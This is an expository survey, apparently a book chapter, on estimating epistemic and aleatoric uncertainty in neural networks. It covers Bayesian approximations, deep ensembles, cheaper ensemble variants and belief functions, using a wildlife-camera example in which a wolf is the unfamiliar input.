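Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In bits, it is H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 1 for an even split between two outcomes and 0 for certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, w)]] + I(y; w | x, D)

The expected entropy, E[H], is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, and researchers usually treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, I, is the rest of the total uncertainty. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge, so researchers treat it as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters.

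Suppose two equally probable networks each give a blurred photograph 50% for deer and 50% for fox. For the photograph of the wolf, one network gives 99% for deer and 1% for fox, and the other gives the reverse. The averaged prediction is 50/50 for both photographs, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for each. Subtracting the average entropy of the two networks' predictions gives their disagreement. That entropy is 1 bit for the blurred photograph and 0.08 bits for the wolf, so the disagreement is zero for the blurred photograph and 0.92 bits for the wolf.

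| Case | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two models, 99/1 and 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Coin before any toss | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Coin after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |

The split can therefore distinguish two photographs with the same averaged prediction. It can't help if both networks give the wolf a 97.6% probability of being a deer, because they don't disagree.

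### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, because the rescaling step requires an integral over every possible setting of millions of weights. Researchers use several methods to approximate the posterior instead.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The true posterior is unknown, but as *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) sets out, minimising the divergence from it is equivalent to minimising

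−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

This expression needs only the likelihood and the prior. It penalises q for giving probability to weights that fit the data badly and for moving away from the prior. At each training step, the program draws every weight as its mean plus its spread times random noise, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust both the mean and the spread. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this approach doubles the number of parameters to learn and slows both training and prediction.

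Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but here they leave it on, run the same photograph through the network perhaps 20 times, and treat the varying outputs as samples. The method adds no parameters, but 20 passes take 20 times as much computation as one. The amount of variation also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

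The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of a trained network and takes the covariance from the curvature of the log-posterior there, so a sharper peak means less uncertainty. For the coin after 1,000 tosses, the curvature at θ = 0.5 is 4,000, so the approximate variance is 1/4,000, or 0.00025, which is almost exactly right. Before any toss, the density is flat and has no peak, so the method fails. For a network of 11 million weights, the full covariance matrix would have more than 10¹⁴ entries, so engineers keep only its diagonal, compress it, or apply the method to the last layer alone.

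Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from the posterior itself. They move through the space of weights and, over a long enough run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to make long moves, is the reference standard, and the 2026 review reports that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it. Some researchers also treat an ensemble of separately trained networks as a set of posterior samples, but *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) accepts this as a valid approximation only in special cases.

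### A ceiling on confidence

The proof by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 along a ray applies to a single set of weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked what happens when the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead. They studied networks with two classes, which produce one score f and turn it into a probability with the logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). If the weights are uncertain, so is the score. With v as the variance of the score, the averaged probability is approximately

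σ( f / √(1 + πv/8) )

Far from the data, multiplying the input by α multiplies both the score and its standard deviation by roughly α. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, so the confidence does too.

Suppose the score is 4, with a standard deviation of 2. The plain network's confidence is 0.982, and the averaged confidence is 0.924. If the score and its standard deviation both become ten times as large, the plain network's confidence is 1 to sixteen decimal places, while the averaged confidence rises only to 0.96 and stays there as both keep growing in proportion.

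That is still high. The theorem guarantees that the limit on confidence is below 1, but how far below depends on how uncertain the weights are. Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to produce such a limit, which is what they mean by being only "a bit" Bayesian.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on pairs of classes that networks often confuse, using noise images multiplied by 100 as the unfamiliar inputs. For a pair from CIFAR-10, average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%, and the AUROC rose from 0.11 to 0.995. Confidence on ordinary test photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The test favoured the method somewhat, because they had set the width of the prior partly by its effect on unscaled noise.

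The gains on real photographs were much smaller. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, from house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 0.788 to 0.804. The proof covers only two-class problems, and on handwritten digits the last-layer method still assigned 99.9% confidence to scaled-up noise. A Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced this to 55.6%, but it is much slower. Predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network, 1.7 with the last-layer method and 151 with the all-layer method.

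### Why the prior over functions matters

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that replacing crude approximations with the exact posterior need not improve on these modest gains. In their thought experiment, the prior contains only two functions, which differ at every input, and the data come from one of them. Once the data have ruled out the other, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs nothing like the training data.

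Real networks can represent far more than two functions, so it matters how the prior spreads its probability over them. Henning and colleagues studied this without approximation by using Bayesian networks with infinitely wide layers, which become Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that allows exact inference. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at inputs x and x′.

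With the popular RBF kernel, this covariance decays with distance: k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), where l is a length chosen in advance. After one exact observation, the variance at a distance r from it is 1 − exp(−r²/l²). That is 0.01 at a tenth of l, 0.63 at l, and above 0.999 at three times l. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, as is needed for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

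The kernels of infinitely wide ReLU networks behave differently. Their prior variance isn't constant, and Henning and colleagues could not relate the covariance to distance. On a toy problem with two clusters of training points, uncertainty followed the clusters closely under the RBF process and much less closely under the ReLU process. When they sampled finite networks with HMC, the uncertainty resembled that of the corresponding infinite network.

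This can fail in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each unit). Multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the output by α, whatever the weights. One exact observation at x therefore also fixes the output at 1,000x, and the exact posterior has no uncertainty there, however unusual that input is. If the observation is noisy, some uncertainty remains, but it grows only as fast as the output. The same proportional growth explains why the last-layer method's confidence levels off along a ray instead of dropping to one half.

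The experiments cover only low-dimensional problems, as Henning and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show how large the effect is for photographs. But they weaken the assumption that a closer approximation to the posterior must detect unfamiliar inputs better. A longer follow-up, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021), argues that there may be a trade-off between detection and generalisation. This is plausible because a prior that treats distant inputs as nearly unrelated to the training data keeps uncertainty about them high, but also lets the network learn little about them.

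### Failure under covariate shift

The Bayesian average can do worse than a single network even when the right answer is on the class list. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, examine a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and sampled with HMC. The Bayesian average was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated versions of the same images its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the MAP network.

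Suppose every photograph in the rangers' training set has a black strip along the bottom edge. The pixels there are always zero, so the weights attached to them never affect a prediction, and the data contain no information about those weights. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and every sampled network has random values for them. In the MAP network, weight decay drives these weights to zero. If the rangers then install a camera that prints the date on the strip, the date has no effect on the MAP network's predictions, but each sampled network multiplies the date's pixels by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

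Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training set. For convolutional layers, which process small patches of the image, the condition applies to the patches. As this explanation predicts, adding noise, which breaks such regularities, was especially harmful, while rotating or shifting the image did little damage. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP network.

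Their remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions in which the training images hardly vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with an ensemble of ten ordinary networks on many of the tests, but they still did worse than a single MAP network on images with altered contrast. HMC also requires a lot of computation. Even the small networks in most of these experiments took several hours on eight graphics processors.

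Methods that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, are less affected by this problem because they stay close to MAP solutions. Their good performance under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence that the exact Bayesian average would also perform well. These results all concern accuracy, but a network that is often wrong may still be useful if its confidence falls with its accuracy.

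Results from small training sets are more encouraging. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compares five Bayesian detection scores with four standard ones, using networks trained on at most 5,000 handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images. The Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than their standard counterparts. The rangers have only a few thousand labelled photographs, so this is closer to their situation than most benchmarks. But Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC networks can be less accurate than MAP networks when data are scarce, so better detection may come with lower accuracy.

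### Criticism of the entropy split

The coin example shows a problem with treating mutual information as the part of uncertainty that data can remove. Before the first toss, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits out of 1. Yet repeated tosses will eventually remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The figure 0.28 is an average over all the coins that the flat prior allows, so it may be far from the correct value for a particular coin.

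*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that mutual information only estimates how much a model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be poor. The paper's demonstration used models simple enough for exact inference, so the error came entirely from having too few observations, and it shrank as observations accumulated.

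Mutual information still works well for choosing which examples to label next. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it beat total entropy at this task, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction in uncertainty better. They suggest this is because mutual information tracks how much can be learned about the parameters from the next observation, which matters more when a person labels only a few examples at a time.

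They prefer to start from a decision and its costs, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss used to train classifiers. Rangers who mind some mistakes more than others would need a different measure.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a case in which mutual information does not fall as training data accumulate. There are two inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at input 1 stays at one bit however much data from input 0 arrive, but a single label from input 1 would reduce it to zero. Epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be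 both the mutual information and the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many different weight settings represent the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the output. No data can determine which arrangement is right, so uncertainty about the weights can remain even when there is little uncertainty about the predictions.

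In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet. Twelve of these produce a distribution over predictions, which can be split into the two estimates. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this at no more than 0.45.

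Disagreement between models, measured by mutual information, was usually not the best signal for unfamiliar inputs either. When the task was to tell clean images from mildly corrupted ones, other summaries of the same distributions often did better. The best method measured distance from the training data inside the network, but it had been trained on the same kind of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became slightly stronger. The ranking might also change for images of new classes, such as a wolf, because they pose a different challenge from corrupted images of known classes.

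### Bayesian methods for large networks

The main practical objection to sampling from the posterior has long been that it takes too much computation. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this objection is out of date. They report that sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as the initial training, but in recent work takes about as long once each chain has a good starting point. They also collect results in which sampling matches or beats strong alternatives. On CIFAR-10, a sampled network with 11.2 million weights reached 91% accuracy, compared with 90% for an ensemble, and gave slightly better probabilities.

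Sommer and Rügamer's largest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. Compared with ordinary training, sampling 218 million of the parameters during fine-tuning raised the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, but worsened the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. They are arguing for sampling and chose their examples to support it. They acknowledge that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters, and that storing and running many sampled copies of a network remains a problem.

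Other researchers add a small set of weights to a network and make only those weights Bayesian. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a language model by freezing its original weights and training small matrices alongside them. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts a probability distribution over these matrices in models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The method required about 0.42 million extra parameters and 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. In the developers' own tests, it reduced expected calibration error by up to 84%, but this doesn't measure how well the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

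Both the Llama 3 experiment and Bayesian-LoRA save resources by keeping most of the network, billions of weights, at single fixed values, as if they were known exactly. If those weights lead the model to process an unfamiliar input as a familiar one, every sampled version inherits the same mistake, and the samples may agree only because they share it.

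## Ensembles and disagreement between models

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained separately, so its samples don't share frozen weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and any disagreement among them counts as epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

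All the networks have the same architecture and the same training set. Each starts from its own random weights and goes through the photographs in its own random order. Each minimises a proper scoring rule, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities (cross-entropy is one). For M networks, five by default, the prediction is

p(y | x) = (1/M) · Σ p(y | x, wₘ)

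Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the KL divergences of the members' predictions from the ensemble's average prediction. Dividing that sum by M, the number of networks, gives the mutual information used for Bayesian neural networks, with the ensemble replacing the posterior.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data, which on average contains only 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling the data gave enough variety. Models left over from cross-validation are each trained on a different part of the data, so they are not a deep ensemble, although *Lost in the Folds* (2026) lists several recent studies that treat them as one.

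### Five networks and a wolf

Training penalises a network only for its predictions on the training photographs. The loss has many low points, and the random start and the order of the photographs determine which one a network reaches. Networks at different low points usually agree about a new photograph of a deer, since it resembles many of the training photographs. They can still make very different predictions for a wolf, because training never penalised their predictions for anything like one.

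*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading explanation of why deep ensembles work. Monte Carlo dropout and simple variational methods, by contrast, only vary the weights around a single low point. In the paper's tests, disagreement within an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.037 on ordinary test images, 0.176 on heavily corrupted ones and 0.277 on images of house numbers.

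However, the members are not guaranteed to disagree. The table gives two sets of invented predictions for the wolf photograph, with probabilities listed in the order deer, fox, badger.

| | Members disagree | Members share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.970, 0.020, 0.010 |
| Network 2 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.980, 0.015, 0.005 |
| Network 3 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.960, 0.035, 0.005 |
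| Network 4 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.990, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Network 5 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.68 | 0.980, 0.015, 0.005 |
| Average | 0.40, 0.42, 0.18 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.006 |
| Entropy of the average | 1.50 bits | 0.183 bits |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.87 bits | 0.178 bits |
| Disagreement | 0.63 bits | 0.004 bits |

When the members disagree, their average is close to an even split between deer and fox, and 0.63 of the 1.50 bits come from disagreement. A ranger who reviews every photograph with more than, say, 0.2 bits of disagreement would see the wolf. When the members make the same error, the ensemble's output for the wolf looks like its output for a clear photograph of a deer, and no threshold on disagreement would separate the two photographs.

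Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether the networks in an ensemble disagree about classes absent from training. They trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and trained on ImageNet's dogs and tested on its other images. Uncertainty on the unseen classes rose as they added networks. In the tests on letters and objects, Monte Carlo dropout still gave confident predictions for some examples from unseen classes. The networks trained on digits agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

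### Performance under increasing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods on data that differ more and more from the training set. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested the methods on rotated and shifted digits, newsgroup posts, 37 million records of online advertisements and bacterial DNA.

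They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, temperature scaling (which divides all the scores by a constant chosen on held-out data), Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that treat only the last layer as uncertain. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the corrupted versions of each test set. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

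| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The ensemble's advantage was largest when the corruption was most severe. Temperature scaling did well on mild corruption, but the constant that suits ordinary photographs is wrong for badly degraded ones. The last-layer methods were no better than a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, though the gains continued up to 50 networks.

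Ensembles were not the best method on every test. Variational inference was best on the digits, and dropout had a lower median calibration error than the ensemble on the advertising records, 0.085 against 0.100. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew. The DNA test is the closest to the rangers' problem, because it mixed 10 kinds of bacteria from the training set with 60 new ones. The ensemble was again the best method there, but when its confidence was 90% or more, it was right less than 65% of the time.

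### Newer architectures and pre-trained models

Later comparisons give the same ranking with smaller margins. In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble of three vision transformers, an architecture that has replaced older image networks in many uses. They separately pre-trained each model on a large version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the standard version, which has 1,000 classes.

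Accuracy rose from 80.7% for one network to 82.2% for the ensemble. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.908 to 0.921 when the images were very different from the training classes, and from 0.780 to 0.788 when they were similar. A wolf would count as similar for a model trained on deer and foxes. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the similar unfamiliar images would also flag 62% of the familiar ones, compared with 63% for a single network, so rangers who used the ensemble would have to review most of their deer photographs.

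Calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.03. Averaging probably caused this, since it lowers confidence while raising accuracy, so an ensemble of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. Temperature scaling brought the error back to 0.01 but reduced the AUROC on similar images to 0.780, the same as the single network's. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but similarly notes that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated.

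Zamyatin and colleagues found a larger benefit with a smaller network that had no pre-training. An ensemble raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers from 0.893 to 0.924, and it reduced calibration error on the most heavily corrupted images from 0.32 to 0.21. Pre-training may explain part of the difference, since a network already trained on millions of varied images leaves an ensemble less to correct. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, ensemble size and test images.

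The best method also depends on the task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on data sets in which several people had labelled each image. It ranked the methods on detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing which examples to label next, and identifying predictions with high regret, which is the error beyond that of the best possible predictor. Some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another. A good AUROC on unfamiliar images therefore does not show that disagreement is a good measure of ignorance in general.

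### Whether one larger network does as well

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accept that an ensemble outperforms each of its members. But they argue that a single larger network can match the ensemble, and that disagreement between members contributes less to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates than researchers had assumed.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ pₖ², which is zero when the prediction is certain. The uncertainty of the ensemble's averaged prediction is exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions. For the five networks that disagree about the wolf, the ensemble's U is 0.63, of which 0.33 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.30 comes from their disagreement.

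As earlier work had found, ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Abe and colleagues then compared shifted and ordinary images for which the members' average uncertainty was the same. If disagreement carried extra information about unfamiliarity, it should still have been higher on the shifted images. Across 13 ensembles, the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. Ensembles disagreed more on shifted images because their individual members were less certain about them.

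They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that had the same average error on CIFAR-10. The two also had the same error on a newly collected version of the test set, and they improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.76. A network's accuracy on ordinary images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones quite closely, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they mixed different architectures.

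There is some evidence against this objection. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift. This is a weak test, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many as the original network, but it does show that extra size alone may not be enough. Abe and colleagues themselves acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve on a given network.

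Their shifted images also all belonged to the original classes, even though the photographs were new, blurred or from another collection. Disagreement might add more for an animal outside those classes, such as a wolf, than it did for a blurred deer. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), an ensemble of five networks trained on records of intensive-care patients had to distinguish those patients from newborns. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for softmax confidence. The test used one ensemble on one data set, without repeated runs or a comparison with a larger single network.

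Paplhám and colleagues raise a point that partly answers the objection. A network may make most of its avoidable errors on images that are ambiguous anyway, in which case a good measure of ignorance should rise and fall with ordinary doubt. A close link between the two is therefore not necessarily a fault in the measure. Even so, disagreement adds little for a ranger who already has the members' own uncertainty.

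*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles and found that training members to disagree often made ensembles of large networks worse, while discouraging disagreement was often harmless. Using stronger members that disagreed less worked better. The objection is therefore well supported for shifted versions of known classes, but for new classes, ensembles still need to be compared with an equally accurate larger network.

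### Cheaper ensembles

Five networks need five times as much training, storage and computation per photograph as one network. Engineers can train and run the members in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Manchingal and colleagues consider these requirements impractical for large models and real-time use. They would also be a problem for a battery-powered camera in a forest.

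Shared-weight ensembles keep one copy of most of the weights. In BatchEnsemble, each layer has a shared weight matrix W, and member i has two short vectors rᵢ and sᵢ. The member's own matrix is

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need 5 million weights, but BatchEnsemble needs only 1.01 million.

The saving can remove the variety that makes an ensemble useful. In the tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble's disagreement on house numbers was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for a deep ensemble, and its AUROC of 0.888 was no better than a single network's 0.893. They trained a fairly small network for a short time, and BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger ones. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), BatchEnsemble also did well on tabular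 data, beating a deep ensemble on every uncertainty measure for one of three shifted data sets.

Other designs fit several members inside one network. Packed ensembles, which divide a network into separate smaller ones, scored below the single vision transformer in the tests by Lafage and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.764 on similar images. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) formed each member by removing different parts of a transformer, with better results. On corrupted ImageNet images, this method averaged 56.5% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for a deep ensemble and 50.2% for a packed one.

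The epinet of Osband and colleagues is a small extra network that takes the large network's internal features and a random vector z, and adds its output to the class scores. Each new z gives a different prediction, so drawing many values of z imitates a large ensemble while running the large network only once. Part of the epinet permanently keeps its random starting weights, which makes the predictions vary with z. Training adjusts the rest to cancel this variation on the training data, but the variation can persist on other inputs. Like the partly frozen Bayesian networks, an epinet inherits any mistake in the large network's features.

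Distillation trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged predictions, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest it when memory is limited. The resulting network takes no more computation to run than any other of its size, but it doesn't learn how much the ensemble's members disagree, because the averages leave that out. Training it on the spread of predictions as well would help, but if it is trained only on photographs of deer, foxes and badgers, its training data will contain few examples of strong disagreement.

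### Errors that every member shares

Measuring disagreement between an ensemble's members doesn't directly compare a new photograph with the training set, a point *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes about neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations. Disagreement signals that the photograph is unfamiliar only if the members happen to respond to it differently.

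The rangers' data could easily produce an error that all the members share. Suppose the deer in their photographs are large and the foxes and badgers are small. Every network can then learn that large animals are deer, whatever its random start, because that rule works on the whole training set. All five will probably classify the wolf as a deer. Mislabelled photographs have a similar effect, since every member trains on the same wrong labels.

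The animal in the shared-error column of the table is not a deer, but the networks give deer an average probability of 0.976, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Adding more networks of the same kind would estimate that average more precisely but would not bring it closer to zero. Statisticians call the scatter between models variance and the error that remains after averaging bias. Jiménez and colleagues (2026), whose work Paplhám and colleagues summarise, retrained models on many data sets drawn from a known artificial source. Methods that output second-order uncertainty captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of their bias.

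Using different architectures may remove errors specific to one design, but not those that come from the photographs and labels. The class list also stays closed, so it still has no place for a wolf. Some newer methods convert the members' predictions into ranges of probability instead of averaging them. This can substantially improve the uncertainty estimate, according to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), but the width of the ranges still depends on how much networks with different random starts happen to disagree.

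## Belief functions and sets of probabilities

Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, represent missing knowledge directly, without relying on disagreement between networks. A model that uses them can assign part of its belief to a group of outcomes, such as "deer or fox", without dividing it between the two.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function assigns each set of outcomes a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which only single outcomes have mass. Suppose a model classifying a photograph assigns a mass of 0.5 to deer, 0.1 to fox and 0.4 to the whole set, {deer, fox, badger}. The 0.4 is uncommitted because the model has no evidence for dividing it among the three animals.

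The same numbers can describe an incomplete log. If a ranger records 50 deer, 10 foxes and 40 animals too far away to identify, and all 100 belong to the three species, then between 50% and 90% of them are deer. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a die with faces 1 and 2 covered. If a covered face lands on top, an observer knows only that the result is 1 or 2. In mathematics, a random set is a random draw whose result is a set of possibilities.

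The belief in a set A is the total mass of all the sets that lie entirely inside A. Its plausibility is the total mass of all the sets that share at least one outcome with A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief serves as a lower probability and plausibility as an upper one.

| Outcome | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
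|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.633 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| Badger | 0 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Deer or fox | 0.6 | 1 | 0.867 |
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions treated as compatible with the evidence. The credal set of a belief function contains every distribution that gives each set of outcomes a probability at least as large as its belief. In this example, the credal set is a triangle. At each corner, the whole 0.4 goes to a single animal, so the probabilities of deer, fox and badger are (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

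Credal sets can express more than belief functions can. For example, the constraint "a deer is at least as probable as a fox" defines a credal set that no belief function describes exactly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends credal sets when data are scarce or conflicting, because a precise probability would be unreliable.

### Reducing a belief function to one distribution

The last column of the table shows the pignistic probability (from the Latin *pignus*, a stake or wager), which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions. It divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members:

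BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all A that contain x

Deer therefore get 0.5 + 0.4/3, or about 0.633. The resulting distribution is also the centre of mass of the credal set, which here is the average of the triangle's three corners.

The uncommitted 0.4 disappears in this step. A model that put masses of 0.633, 0.233 and 0.133 on the three single animals, with nothing uncommitted, would have the same pignistic probabilities. The loss is greatest when there is no evidence and the whole list has a mass of 1. Each animal then gets a probability of 1/3, just as it would if each had a mass of 1/3 because the photograph was known to show the three with equal probability. A belief function distinguishes these two cases, which softmax cannot do, but the distinction is lost when the belief function is reduced to one distribution.

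The wolf is still not on the list. The belief in "deer, fox or badger" is always 1, so the plausibility of a wolf is always 0, even if the model leaves all its mass uncommitted.

### Mass on the empty set

The usual theory of belief functions gives the empty set no mass, because it assumes that one of the listed outcomes is true. Smets's transferable belief model allows the empty set to have mass, and on the open-world reading this mass is belief that none of the listed outcomes is true.

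Such mass can arise when two sources of evidence conflict. Suppose the camera's network puts 0.9 on deer and 0.1 on the whole list, while a microphone puts 0.8 on fox and 0.2 on the whole list. If the sources are independent, the standard way to combine them is to multiply each pair of masses and assign each product to the outcomes the two sets share. Deer and fox share none, so their product, 0.72, goes to the empty set. That leaves 0.18 on deer, 0.08 on fox and 0.02 on the whole list.

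Dempster's original rule discards the 0.72 and divides the other masses by 0.28, which gives deer 0.64, fox 0.29 and the whole list 0.07. Smets's version keeps the 0.72 as a warning. But a broken microphone would produce the same figure, as would a fox barking just outside the frame while a deer walks past, so the warning is not specific evidence of a wolf. When a decision has to be made, Smets's pignistic formula also rescales the remaining masses to add up to one, which removes the warning.

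### The case against a single distribution

Manchingal and colleagues use this mathematics in a position paper to argue that machine learning needs second-order measures. Their central premise is that a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance, because it must divide probability among the outcomes even when no evidence supports any particular division.

The random-set paper illustrates this with a murder that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw a man, but there is a 20% chance that the witness was drunk. A belief function puts 0.8 on {Peter, John} and 0.2 on all three suspects. Peter's probability can then be anything from 0 to 1, while Mary's is at most 0.2. A probability distribution has to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John, though the testimony does not distinguish them.

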